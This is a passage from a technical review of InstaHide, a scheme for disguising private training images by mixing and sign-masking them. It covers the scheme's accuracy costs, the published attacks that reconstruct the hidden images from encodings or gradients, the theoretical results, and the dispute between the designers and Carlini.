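How many images can be mixed before this benefit stops growing depends on the data and the method. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues saw no further gain from blending three or more. *HydraMix* (2025) mixes the features of several images to create extra training examples for small datasets, not to hide the images. In a search over two to five images, the best number was three on ciFAIR-100, a version of CIFAR-100, and five on STL-10, which has larger images, while four worked well on every dataset tested. More mixing can therefore raise accuracy when training images are scarce, as they often are in a single hospital, but *HydraMix* doesn't show whether this would still hold if the mixed images were also masked.

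### Why the loss grows with $k$

Each additional partner makes the private image fainter relative to the rest of the blend. Suppose that the $k$ images are unrelated and that their pixels all have variance $v$. An image with weight $\lambda_i$ contributes $\lambda_i^2 v$ to the variance of the blend, so its share is

$$\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j^2} .$$

With equal weights, each image supplies $1/k$ of the variance, which is half for two images, a quarter for four and a sixth for six. Unequal weights can make a private image's share much smaller. In the cross-dataset version, the two private images might have weights of 0.15 each and the two public images 0.35 each, which InstaHide's limits allow. Each private image would then supply about 8 per cent of the variance.

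The network also learns from the labels of partners drawn from the private set. Public partners have no labels, and *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* (Luo, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) calls them the "noise component" of an encoding because they are useless for the classification task. That probably explains why accuracy was slightly lower with public partners at the same $k$. The two private images would on average have half of the total weight at $k = 4$ and a third at $k = 6$. InstaHide keeps their combined weight from falling much further by setting a minimum of 0.3, so the small loss between $k = 4$ and $k = 6$ is weak evidence of what would happen without that minimum.

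The mask reduces accuracy differently, by removing the distinction between pixels that are brighter than average and pixels that are darker. A light bone on a dark background disappears if both are equally far from the average, because they then have the same magnitude.

Mixing makes the missing signs more harmful. In an example from Luo and colleagues, one image has a pixel value of −0.8 and a weight of 0.5, and another has a value of 1 and a weight of 0.3. The blended value is −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, a magnitude of 0.1. If both pixels had been positive, the magnitude would have been 0.7. Without the mask, a partner image only adds to the private image, and such additions tend to cancel out over many blends. When only magnitudes remain, the same partner image can strengthen a pixel or nearly erase it, depending on signs the network doesn't receive.

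One might expect a new random mask on every image to ruin training altogether, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't, because a network can learn to ignore the signs. The units of these networks typically output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$, and

$$|z| = \max(0, z) + \max(0, -z),$$

so two units are enough to turn a masked pixel value into its magnitude. In the 2021 gradient study by Huang and colleagues, the mask cost a little over 2 points on CIFAR-10 at both $k = 4$ and $k = 6$, while the loss from mixing alone grew from about 1 point to 3.

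Mixed labels are also less informative than plain ones. A label such as "0.4 cat, 0.3 ship, 0.2 truck, 0.1 dog" gives the classes in a blend and their weights, but not which shapes belong to which class. And if a test image is mixed with others, the network has to classify one image from an input that contains several.

Carlini and colleagues worked out what this means for a task with two equally common classes. All $k$ images in a blend belong to the same class with probability $2^{-(k-1)}$, which is 1/2 for two images, 1/8 for four and 1/32 for six. On two-image blends, a very good network would be right almost every time when the classes agree and half the time when they differ, so its accuracy would be about 75 per cent.

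InstaHide did much better than that because it encodes each test image ten times and averages the predictions. In a single encoding, a partner can easily have a larger weight than the test image, but the same wrong class is unlikely to have the largest weight repeatedly. If the network always returned the exact mixed label for blends of four images from ten equally common classes, the test image would give its own class an average weight of 0.25. The three partners' combined weight of 0.75 would spread evenly over the ten classes, adding 0.075 to each. The correct class would therefore average 0.325, against 0.075 for every other class. This average lead equals $1/k$, so it shrinks from 0.25 at $k = 4$ to 0.17 at $k = 6$, and the network's own errors can overturn it more easily.

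### Encoding the test images

Leaving the test images plain avoids this confusion but makes them less like the images the network trained on. On MNIST and the CIFAR collections, the two effects roughly balance, and accuracy with encoded and plain test images differs by at most 0.4 points. On ImageNet, accuracy is 72.6 per cent with encoded test images but 1.4 per cent with plain ones, close to the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

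Huang and colleagues report this collapse without explaining it. One possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that plain images can produce much larger sums in the network's first layer than the masked images used in training. This layer computes weighted sums over small patches of pixels. In a masked image the signs are random, so the terms largely cancel and a sum over $n$ values grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. In a smooth plain image, neighbouring pixels have the same sign, so the sum can grow like $n$. The standard ResNeXt-50 starts with patches of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 values, so a plain image could produce sums up to 12 times as large as those seen in training. Networks for CIFAR images usually start with patches of 3 by 3, for which the factor is about 5.

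A hospital that trains on large encoded images will probably have to encode every new X-ray too. If it uses ten encodings per image, it also has to run the classifier ten times for each patient.

### How many encodings each image gets

In the CIFAR experiments, InstaHide re-encoded each private image in each of the 200 epochs. When Huang and colleagues gave ordinary Mixup a single fixed blend per image, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by the roughly 20 points mentioned earlier, even without a mask. When Mixup drew new partners in every epoch, the loss at $k = 4$ was only about 1 point in the 2021 study. The two experiments may differ in other ways, and the 2020 paper doesn't give the $k$ of the fixed blends, but the gap between the two losses is far larger than any difference in accuracy between $k = 4$ and $k = 6$.

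Fresh encodings help for two reasons. First, changing the partners stops the network from memorising them, as it can when the 50,000 blends are fixed. Second, the private image is the only constant part across many blends, so its effect on the weights accumulates while its partners' effects tend to cancel, much as in the averaging attack on Mixup.

Encoding each image more times therefore helps both the classifier and the attacker. Carlini and colleagues observe that accurate models need many encodings per image, while InstaHide's designers claimed better security with fewer. The number of encodings is a second setting, besides $k$, that trades accuracy against privacy.

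One compromise is to pretrain a network on public images and then train it only briefly on the private ones. The InstaHide paper tests this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which it treats as public, and then fine-tuned for ten epochs on encoded CIFAR-10 images. The network reached 83 per cent accuracy, about 8 points less than InstaHide achieved with 200 epochs and 12 less than plain training. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of encodings, because the network also had much less time to adapt to the new classes.

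*FedMix* (Yoon, Shin and colleagues, 2021) also uses each image in only one blend, but for a different purpose. In its version of federated learning, each participant splits its data into groups of $M$ images and sends the others only the average of each group. A hospital with 1,000 X-rays and $M = 10$ would share 100 averages. A larger $M$ gives more privacy but passes on less useful information, and with $M = 1$ the hospital would share the X-rays themselves. Yoon and colleagues note that the averages contain much less usable information than ordinary images, so each participant trains mainly on its own plain images and uses the others' averages as a supplement. This avoids most of the accuracy problem, but the gradients then come from undisguised images.

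### Is mixing cheaper than adding noise?

Huang and colleagues also compared InstaHide with random noise, using CIFAR-10 and $k = 2$. They trained one network on masked blends of two private images, $\sigma \circ ((1-\alpha)x_i + \alpha x_j)$, and another on $(1-\alpha)x_i + e$, where $e$ is Laplace noise, a common choice in differential privacy. They scaled the noise so that its average magnitude matched that of $\alpha x_j$. As $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy with noise fell from about 94 per cent to about 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing, while InstaHide's accuracy stayed above 90 per cent.

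Much of this result follows from the set-up. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the blend is $0.1x_i + 0.9x_j$, and 90 per cent of its label belongs to $x_j$. Since $x_j is also a labelled training image, the two images have swapped roles, and the blend is as easy to learn from as one with $\alpha = 0.1$. Noise has no label, so at $\alpha = 0.9$ the second network has to learn the class of $x_i$ from about 1 per cent of the pixel variance.

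The same swap undermines the comparison as a test of privacy. At $\alpha = 0.9$, InstaHide hides $x_i$ well but leaves $x_j$ almost unmixed, protected by little more than the mask. InstaHide usually caps any single weight at 0.65, which rules out this blend and allows only values of $\alpha$ between 0.35 and 0.65. The most dramatic part of the comparison therefore covers settings that nobody should use.

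*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) describes adding noise as mixing an image with a random sample unrelated to the data, and notes that Mixup improves a model's performance while noise does not. Mixing in a second labelled image therefore reduces accuracy less than adding an equal amount of noise. Showing that it also gives more privacy for the same accuracy would require adjusting both methods until they resisted the same attack equally well, then comparing the accuracy of the two networks.

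### More recent measurements

The InstaHide figures date from 2020 and 2021 and come from convolutional networks. A search found no image measurements from 2025 or 2026 that used other values of $k$, higher resolutions or newer architectures such as vision transformers. It is therefore unclear whether a modern network would lose more or less accuracy than ResNet-18 did.

The closest recent test of how accuracy changes as more examples are mixed was done on text, not images. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) presents a method for split learning, in which a client runs the first part of a language model and a server runs the rest. The client mixes the internal representations of its private text with those of other samples. When the number of mixed samples ($k$) rose from 3 to 10, accuracy on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, stayed between 83.6 and 85.2 per cent. On GSM8K, a set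 of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 44.3 to 40.7 per cent. Training on CoLA also took 41 per cent longer, because the client had to process more samples for every private one.

These numbers suggest that the accuracy lost with a larger $k$ depends on the task, but they don't apply to InstaHide, which mixes raw pixels and has a mask. *The Art of Mixology* attributes the difference between tasks to multi-step generation, which is more sensitive to small errors in the representations. One wrong step can make the solution to a mathematics problem wrong, whereas CoLA requires only a single choice between two options.

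## Can the private images be recovered from the encoded ones?

The private images can be recovered if the attacker has many encodings of each one. In late 2020, Carlini and colleagues recovered recognisable copies of all 100 private images in the InstaHide challenge, where each encoding mixes two private images with four public ones. A later attack also worked with fewer encodings and with shifted or cropped images. The evidence for recovery is weaker when the attacker has only one encoding per image, or when each encoding mixes more than two private images.

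### Finding encodings that share an image

The attack starts by replacing every pixel value with its absolute value. This cancels the mask and, as Huang and colleagues had noted in an appendix, loses no other information. *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a cat. The photograph looks like noise with a random mask applied, but its absolute values still clearly show a cat.

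Mixing makes it harder to make out the private images from the absolute pixel values. *On InstaHide, Phase Retrieval, and Sparse Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attack by Jagielski on blends of two private images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar magnitudes, so large regions of both images remain visible. The attack fails with more than two images, and the attacker then has to combine several encodings.

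Carlini and colleagues trained a neural network to identify pairs of encodings that share a private image. They made the training pairs themselves, using shrunken ImageNet pictures as the public images and pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 as the private ones, so they needed none of the victim's data. The network was right on 91 per cent of the pairs held back from training.

That accuracy is too low to sort the encodings pair by pair. In the challenge, each private image appears in 100 of the 5,000 encodings, so an encoding shares a private image with about 198 others and none with the remaining 4,800. If the network errs equally often on both kinds of pair, it will flag about 180 correct matches and 430 false ones for each encoding.

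The attack therefore combines many comparisons. It starts a group with one encoding, then repeatedly adds the encoding most similar to the whole group until there are about 25 members. An encoding that contains the group's common image should resemble nearly all the members, while a false match should resemble only some. A group could form around either of the first encoding's two private images, but few other encodings contain both, so the members soon have only one in common. Repeating this from every encoding produces 5,000 overlapping groups, which k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts into 100 clusters, one per private image.

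Carlini and colleagues then trained a second network to compare an encoding with four members of a cluster at once. Four examples give a better idea of the image they share, and accuracy rose to 96 per cent.

Finally, the attack matches encodings to private images by solving a minimum-cost flow problem. The solution is the best overall matching in which each encoding goes to exactly two private images and each private image receives exactly 100 encodings. The attacker knows these numbers because InstaHide's code makes two shuffled lists of the private images in every epoch and pairs them up, so each image appears twice per epoch for 50 epochs. In preliminary experiments, a slightly modified attack worked equally well when the number of encodings per image varied.

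### Solving for the pixels

Averaging the absolute values of all the encodings assigned to an image gives a recognisable but noisy picture. To get a better picture, the attacker needs the mixing weights, which they can read from the labels because InstaHide doesn't mask labels and doesn't assign any to public images.

*InstaHide's Sample Complexity When Mixing Two Private Images* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes this step in detail. (The first author is Baihe Huang, not Yangsibo Huang of the InstaHide paper.) The class that appears in the labels of all the encodings in a cluster must be the class of their common image. If that class is "cat" and one encoding has the label "0.3 cat, 0.2 ship", the cat picture has a weight of 0.3 in that encoding. When both private images belong to the same class, the label gives only their combined weight, and the attack splits it equally between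 them.

That leaves the pixels. For one pixel position, let $a$ be the list of 100 unknown private values, $b$ the 5,000 magnitudes in the encodings, and $M$ the table of weights, with one row per encoding and two non-zero entries in each row. Then

$$b = |Ma + e| ,$$

where $e$ is the contribution of the public images. Without the absolute value, this would be an ordinary least-squares problem with 50 equations for every unknown. With it, each magnitude could have come from a positive or a negative blend. The attack starts from a guess for $a$, chooses for each encoding the sign that requires the smaller public contribution, and improves the guess by gradient descent. This amounts to minimising

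$$\big\lVert \, |Ma| - b \, \big\rVert^2 .$$

Carlini and colleagues print $M|a|$ in their formula instead of $|Ma|$. Baihe Huang and colleagues believe this is a typo. They are probably right, because the paper by Carlini and colleagues describes choosing between two candidate values for the public contribution, while the printed formula allows only one. Luo and colleagues took the formula literally and blamed it for colour shifts in the reconstructions. Carlini and colleagues corrected the colours with a 73-parameter network that they trained on their own images.

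### Results and computing time

Carlini and colleagues describe their 100 reconstructions from the challenge as nearly identical to the private images. InstaHide's designers had not published the originals, so Carlini and colleagues compared the reconstructions with images recovered by a second attack, on the random-number generator. They could compare directly with the originals for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They encoded 100 test images from each collection into 5,000 encodings with $k = 6$, and recovered close copies without changing any settings. The designers called the first challenge reconstructions they saw only vaguely correct, with unclear areas and shifted colours.

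The two sides also give different times for the attack, because only the designers include the ten hours spent training the similarity network. The designers counted 11 hours on Google's best graphics processors (GPUs), while the attackers' paper gives less than an hour for the challenge. Carlini's own total, training included, is about 12 hours on a P100, an older GPU, at a rental cost of less than $20. The attacker has to train the network only once, and Carlini and colleagues used the same one for the challenge and both CIFAR collections. For the CIFAR tests, they report about two GPU hours and two hours on an ordinary processor. Comparing all the pairs took two hours in the CIFAR tests but ten minutes on the challenge, although both sets have 5,000 encodings. They don't explain the difference, which may reflect different hardware.

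These tests used small sets of 32-by-32-pixel images, which are far smaller than X-rays. Larger images probably wouldn't be safer, because the attack solves each pixel position separately. A larger image only adds more problems of the same size, and it gives the similarity network more to compare.

A larger number of private images would be a greater obstacle. A hospital that encoded 1,000 X-rays for 50 epochs would produce 50,000 encodings and 100 times as many pairs as the challenge. At the speeds reported, comparing them all would take between 17 and 200 hours, which is still feasible. But each encoding would still have only about 198 true matches, now among 50,000 candidates, so false matches would be a bigger problem.

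### The flaw in the random numbers

Carlini and colleagues also found a mistake in InstaHide's code, which drew its masks, weights and partner images from the Mersenne Twister, a common random-number generator not meant for security. The generator's starting value, or seed, determines its entire output, and there were only $2^{32}$ possible seeds, about 4.3 billion. Testing one seed took about 0.1 milliseconds, so testing them all took 120 processor hours, or a little over an hour on 100 cores.

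An attacker with the right seed can reproduce and undo every mask. The attacker can also use the seed to learn which images each encoding contains and their exact weights, and so can skip the matching and solve an ordinary least-squares problem. An attacker who also has the public images can subtract them and recover every pixel of the private images exactly. Carlini and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10. They couldn't do the same on the challenge because the designers hadn't released its public images.

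A secure random number generator fixes this flaw, which the main attack doesn't depend on. But the flaw existed only because InstaHide flips signs. If it had published absolute values instead, the signs could not have been recovered even with the seed.

### Would mixing more images help?

Carlini and colleagues argue that a larger $k$ makes the clustering attack better, and that InstaHide would remain broken even with $k$ above 100. The attack treats the public images as noise, and the more unrelated images are added together, the closer their sum gets to the Gaussian noise for which least squares works best. Huang and colleagues had estimated that undoing an encoding takes about $N^{k-2}$ attempts, where $N$ is the number of public images, so that security should improve rapidly with $k$. That estimate doesn't apply to the clustering attack, because the attack doesn't search for the public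 images.

Whether this is true depends on the weights. InstaHide's cross-dataset version gives the two private images a combined weight of at least 0.3. Suppose it is exactly 0.3, and the public images share the remaining 0.7 equally. If the images are unrelated and equally strong, the public noise has a standard deviation of $0.7/\sqrt{k-2}$ times that of a single image. This is 0.49 for $k = 4$, 0.35 for $k = 6$ and 0.07 for $k = 102$. Adding public images then reduces the noise, because they cancel one another out, while the private images keep their strength.

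Without the minimum, the private weights would shrink too. With equal weights for all $k$ images, the public noise is $\sqrt{k-2}$ times as strong as each private image, which is twice as strong for $k = 6$ and ten times as strong for $k = 102$. An attacker would then need many more encodings, but a classifier would also have much less to learn from.

The attackers' paper supports the claim about $k$ above 100 with this kind of argument, but the attacks it reports on many encodings used $k = 6$. Luo and colleagues compared $k = 4$ with $k = 6$. Raising $k$ to 6 made their own attack's reconstructions slightly worse and made almost no difference to a version of Carlini's attack. They concluded that $k = 6$ was no more secure than $k = 4$.

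### Attacking a single encoding

The clustering attack needs several encodings of each image, so the obvious defense is to release only one. The April 2021 revision of Carlini and colleagues' paper also describes an attack on images that have only one released encoding.

The attack first restores the signs. Carlini and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues before them, adapted a network for colouring black-and-white photographs and trained it to reconstruct a blend from its absolute values. The network recovered most of the mask in the majority of cases. The attack then compares the unmasked blend with every public image, using the structural similarity formula SSIM, and subtracts the best match, assuming its weight is $1/k$. It repeats this until only the private image is left.

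The test used 100 encodings with $k = 4$, each made from one private CIFAR-10 image and three images from a public set of 9,900. The attack found all three public images in 69 per cent of cases and at least two in 85 per cent. When it found all three and the signs were right, the recovered private image was nearly perfect. The attack made only about 30,000 comparisons per encoding, although there are about $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ ways to choose three images from 9,900.

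The test was easier than a realistic attack in several ways. The attacker knew the whole public set, which was more than a thousand times smaller than ImageNet. The public images were whole pictures, whereas the recommended version of InstaHide uses random patches, which are harder to match. Each encoding contained one private image, while the cross-dataset version mixes two. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar search with $k = 6$, two private images and randomly cropped patches, the search did little better than chance. The 69 per cent result shows that releasing one encoding is not safe in general, but it doesn't measure the risk the hospitals would run with $k = 6$ and patches from millions of images.

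Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the full public set is a strong assumption. They conclude that if a single encoding is secure at all, part of its security must come from keeping the "public" images secret.

### Shifted, rotated and cropped images

Developers often shift, rotate or crop training images at random, a practice called data augmentation, so that a network doesn't depend on exact positions. InstaHide's code includes it, though the challenge images had none. Augmentation disrupts the clustering attack because a given pixel position no longer shows the same part of the private image in every encoding. Luo and colleagues found that, with moderate augmentation, the kind of network Carlini and colleagues had used to match encodings was only 71 per cent accurate.

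They designed a replacement that processes the centre of each encoding in full detail and the whole encoding in reduced detail. This gives less weight to the edges, where augmentation leaves meaningless pixels. The replacement was 92 per cent accurate.

To reconstruct each private image, Luo and colleagues trained a "fusion-denoising network" on encodings whose originals they knew. The attack first divides each encoding by the private image's weight, so that the image is equally strong in all of them. It also reduces the influence of the noisiest encodings. The network then shrinks and re-enlarges its representation of each encoding, which spreads the information in each pixel over its neighbours, so small misalignments matter less. Finally, it merges the encodings and removes the remaining noise.

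Luo and colleagues scored the results by SSIM, where 1 means identical images. The table compares Carlini's attack, the same attack with the improved matching network, and the fusion-denoising attack, all with $k = 6$. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. The first two score columns are for mild augmentation, and the last is for strong augmentation, equivalent to shifting an image by up to a quarter of its width.

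| Private images | Attack | 10 encodings, mild | 50 encodings, mild | 50 encodings, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Carlini and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | With improved matching | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fusion-denoising | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Carlini and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| CelebA | With improved matching | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
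| CelebA | Fusion-denoising | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The fusion-denoising attack still did better against strong augmentation than Carlini's did against mild augmentation. The network behind these results was trained on CIFAR-10, so an attacker doesn't need examples of the victim's type of image. Luo and colleagues also found that augmentation had little effect on a classifier's accuracy, so the hospitals could use it, but it would give them little protection.

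### What theory says about random images

These attacks exploit the regularities of photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues asked whether data without such regularities would be safer by studying Gaussian images, whose pixels are drawn independently from a normal distribution. A single equal blend of two private Gaussian images is not enough to recover them, because swapping their values at any set of positions gives the same blend. With $d$ pixels, there are $2^d$ equally likely explanations.

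Several encodings together reveal more. Let $u$ and $v$ be the values of two blends at the same pixel position, scaled to variance 1, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The average product of their magnitudes is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|uv| = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho \arcsin \rho\right).$$

If each blend mixes two private images equally, $\rho$ is 0, ½ or 1 when two blends have no, one or two images in common, and the average product is 0.64, 0.72 or 1, respectively. With enough pixels, an attacker can therefore count the shared images despite the mask, without training a network. If the blends also contain known public images, Chen, Li and colleagues first identify these by a form of phase retrieval.

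Next, the attacker looks for six encodings that contain the six possible pairs of four private images. At every pixel position, this gives six magnitudes for four unknown values, and they can try all $2^6$ combinations of signs. The solution is exact, except that it doesn't reveal the signs of the private pixels. With $n$ private images, about $n^{4/3}$ encodings are enough for such a set to appear. For the hospital's 1,000 X-rays, that is 10,000 encodings, ignoring constant factors.

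Baihe Huang and colleagues showed that about $n \log n$ encodings are enough to recover all $n$ private images. They treat each private image as a point and each encoding as a line between two points. The attacker knows only which lines share a point. Hassler Whitney proved that this determines the whole network, apart from very small exceptions, as long as the network is connected. About $n \log n$ random lines are enough to connect it.

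However, their method then tries every combination of signs across all the encodings, which takes exponential time. They also proved that even approximately solving this sign problem is NP-hard in the worst case. A stronger version of the result assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which AI models refuted in October 2026, so that version is no longer supported. As with subset sum, worst-case hardness did not protect real images, because the gradient descent of Carlini and colleagues handles the sign problem well enough on photographs, although it has no guarantee.

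Both theorems left open whether mixing more private images would make recovery harder. With four private images per encoding, the bound of Chen, Li and colleagues rises from $n^{4/3}$ to $n^{3.6}$, or about $6 \times 10^{10}$ encodings of 1,000 X-rays. *Symmetric Sparse Boolean Matrix Factorization and Applications* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2021) then gave a polynomial-time method for any number $k$ of private images per encoding, which needs only $nk$ encodings, up to logarithmic factors.

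Their method assumes that the attacker can already tell which encodings overlap, and it recovers only "heavy" pixels, whose magnitude is at least on the order of $k$ times the average at that position. At any position, at most one image in $k$ can reach $k$ times the average, so most of each picture would be missing. The result makes it unlikely that mixing more private images gives strong security, but it is not a working attack on photographs. Zhao Song, one of InstaHide's four designers, co-authored all three theoretical papers.

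### The designers' reply

InstaHide's designers responded publicly in November 2020, about a week after receiving a draft of the attack. Sanjeev Arora, the senior author, wrote that InstaHide "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA". The designers argued that the attack, which needed several hours on powerful computers to recover 100 images, was not yet cost-effective in the settings they had in mind. They also pointed out that the challenge supplied 50 epochs of encodings, while users could release fewer. A developer could pretrain on public images and use the private ones for only ten epochs, and someone who only wanted a finished model to classify an image would release a single encoding of it.

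In December, InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize, and Carlini published a sharp response. He praised the first author's experiments and code, but objected that the InstaHide paper never defines privacy, so no experiment could refute its claim to provide privacy. He also complained that the designers disclosed how little security they had intended only after the attack. RSA users can choose a longer key if attacks improve, but InstaHide has no comparable security parameter. Carlini had also criticised the designers for staying in the competition, but later added a correction saying that the committee had known about the attack when it gave the award, because the designers had told it.

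Carlini is right that InstaHide's designers never said which attacks it should resist, or for how long, but they did make a refutable claim. Their estimate of $N^{k-2}$ attempts, or about $10^{28}$ for $k = 6$, was specific enough to test, and the attack on the challenge refuted it.

The argument about cost is weak because $20 would deter few people who wanted 100 medical images, and later attacks can reuse the trained network. For comparison, Carlini notes that the first machine to break DES, an older encryption standard, cost $250,000 to build.

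The reply about fewer encodings was stronger. The designers reported that the attackers had conceded that their original method would probably fail after only ten epochs. The revised paper partly answers this with the single-encoding attack, which works under the favourable conditions described above. Luo and colleagues tested a case closer to the designers' scenario. Ten epochs give about 20 encodings of each private image, and with that many the fusion-denoising attack scored between 0.56 and 0.66 on the four collections they tested, only about 0.05 to 0.07 less than with 50.

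Later researchers have largely accepted that InstaHide is broken when the attacker has the encodings. *Adaptive Hybrid Masking Strategy for Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Against Model Inversion Attack* (2024), for example, treats Mixup and InstaHide as already defeated when used alone. The designers' remaining objection was that attackers in federated learning usually see gradients instead of encodings, and the revised paper does not test that case.

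## Are the images safer when the attacker sees only gradients or the finished model?

InstaHide's images are somewhat safer when the attacker sees only gradients. In the main test, from 2021, an attacker with generous extra information still recovered vaguely identifiable images, but needed far more computation than for undisguised images. This protection assumes that the server follows the protocol. A server that alters the model can often recover the network's inputs exactly from the gradients, which would give it the encodings themselves. An attacker who sees only the finished model tends to learn what a class looks like rather than recover particular images, but recent attacks of this kind are stronger than the standard tests suggested.

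### How gradient inversion works

The attacker knows the network's weights and has a gradient $g^*$ that a hospital computed from a private batch. They search for a batch $x$ that would produce the same gradient. In the version by Geiping and colleagues, they minimise

$$1 - \frac{\langle g(x), g^* \rangle}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert g^* \rVert} + \alpha \, \mathrm{TV}(x) ,$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient that the network produces for the guess $x$.

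The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction, which makes the distance 0 whatever their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a distance of 0, while (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, have a distance of 1. Ignoring length helps because a gradient's length depends strongly on how well the network already classifies the image.

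Many different images can produce nearly the same gradient, and most of them look like noise, so the second term, total variation, favours smooth images. *GI-SMN* (Qian, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.02, and a row with 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 1.13. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term.

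The search itself resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

1. The attacker fills $x$ with random noise.
2. They run $x$ through the network and compute $g(x)$.
3. They work out how a small change in each pixel would affect the objective.
4. They adjust all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and return to step 2.

Step 3 requires the derivative of a gradient, so each round takes a lot of computation. In the 2021 test, 10,000 rounds took about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

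The search is much easier if the attacker knows the labels of the private images and the batch normalisation statistics. Batch normalisation is a step in many networks that subtracts the batch's mean from each internal quantity and divides by its standard deviation. An attacker who knows these means and variances can normalise the guess exactly as the hospital normalised the real batch. Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the attack by Geiping and colleagues assumed the attacker knew both the labels and the statistics. Without the statistics, the attack no longer recovered a recognisable picture from the gradient of a single ImageNet photograph.

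### The 2021 comparison of defences

The 2020 InstaHide paper showed pictures from a gradient-matching attack on Mixup and InstaHide. In 2021, InstaHide's four designers and Samyak Gupta measured the leakage. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several defences and attacked 50 images in batches of 1, 16 and 32. The attacker knew the labels and the normalisation statistics.

Against Mixup and InstaHide, the attacker must first recover encoded images from the gradients of 20 epochs, then decode them with the regression from Carlini and colleagues' clustering attack. Huang and colleagues also told the attacker which images each blend contained and with what weights, so the attacker did not need to do the clustering. They tested only the inside-dataset version of InstaHide, which they call the weaker one, and not the version that blends in public images.

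InstaHide's mask destroys smoothness, so the attack applied total variation to the absolute pixel values. This still helps the attacker less than it would on unmasked images, because two neighbouring pixels with the same magnitude $m$ may have equal values or differ by $2m$, and the smoothness term is the same in both cases.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent and LPIPS, where higher scores mean less leakage. The last column gives the score of the best reconstruction in batches of 32, which matters most to the patient whose image was reconstructed.

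| Defence | Accuracy | LPIPS, batch 1 | LPIPS, batch 16 | LPIPS, batch 32 | Best image, batch 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.37 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Pruning, 70% | 93.01 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Pruning, 90% | 90.57 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pruning, 99% | 88.61 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Pruning, 99.9% | 83.58 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mixup, $k=4$ | 92.31 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
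| Mixup, $k=6$ | 90.41 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| InstaHide, $k=4$ | 90.04 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| InstaHide, $k=6$ | 88.20 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| InstaHide, $k=4$, with 90% pruning | 86.10 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

InstaHide leaked less than Mixup at every batch size. Raising its $k$ from 4 to 6 lowered accuracy by 1.8 points but gave almost no extra protection. At batch size 32, the average score stayed at 0.69 and the best reconstruction's at 0.56.

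The test's design partly explains this. In 20 epochs, $N$ private images produce $20N$ encodings, so the attacker has 20 equations for every unknown pixel value, whatever $k$ is. A larger $k$ might make it harder to work out which images each blend contains, but the attacker in this test already had that information.

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Against Gradient Leakage Attacks via Learning to Obscure Data*, found the same pattern in a separate test with single-image batches. On CIFAR-10, raising $k$ from 4 to 6 left InstaHide's score after decoding almost unchanged (0.395 and 0.394) but lowered accuracy from 91.8 to 88.5 per cent. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the same change lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and the score from 0.29 to 0.24, which means slightly more leakage. These InstaHide scores are well below the 0.58 and 0.61 of the 2021 test. One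 possible reason is that the attacker combined 50 recovered encodings rather than 20 epochs' worth.

Mixup did worse still. At batch size 16 in the 2021 test, its images leaked more than undisguised ones, with scores of 0.34 and 0.31 against 0.45. Wan and colleagues measured 0.04 to 0.05 for Mixup after decoding, against 0.10 without any defence. This is probably because the attacker combined many observations of each Mixup image, which reduces errors, but recovered each undefended image from a single gradient. Mixup itself probably doesn't make gradients more revealing, but blending without a mask didn't protect the images enough to offset the attacker's advantage from combining observations.

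### Dropping most of the gradient

Gradient pruning disguises the gradient instead of the image. A hospital sets the smallest entries in its gradient to zero before sending it. Zhu and colleagues had suggested that removing 70 per cent of entries would be enough, but in the 2021 test the images were still recognisable at 90 per cent. Huang and colleagues concluded that stopping the attack might require removing 99.9 per cent, which lowers accuracy by almost 10 points.

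This is less surprising given how many gradient entries remain after pruning. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so pruning 99.9 per cent of the gradient leaves about 11,000 entries, more than the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Pruning and InstaHide interfere with different stages of the attack, so a defender can combine them. InstaHide with $k=4$ and 90 per cent pruning made the reconstructions almost unrecognisable at batch size 32. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points, so the classifier made more than twice as many mistakes as the undefended one.

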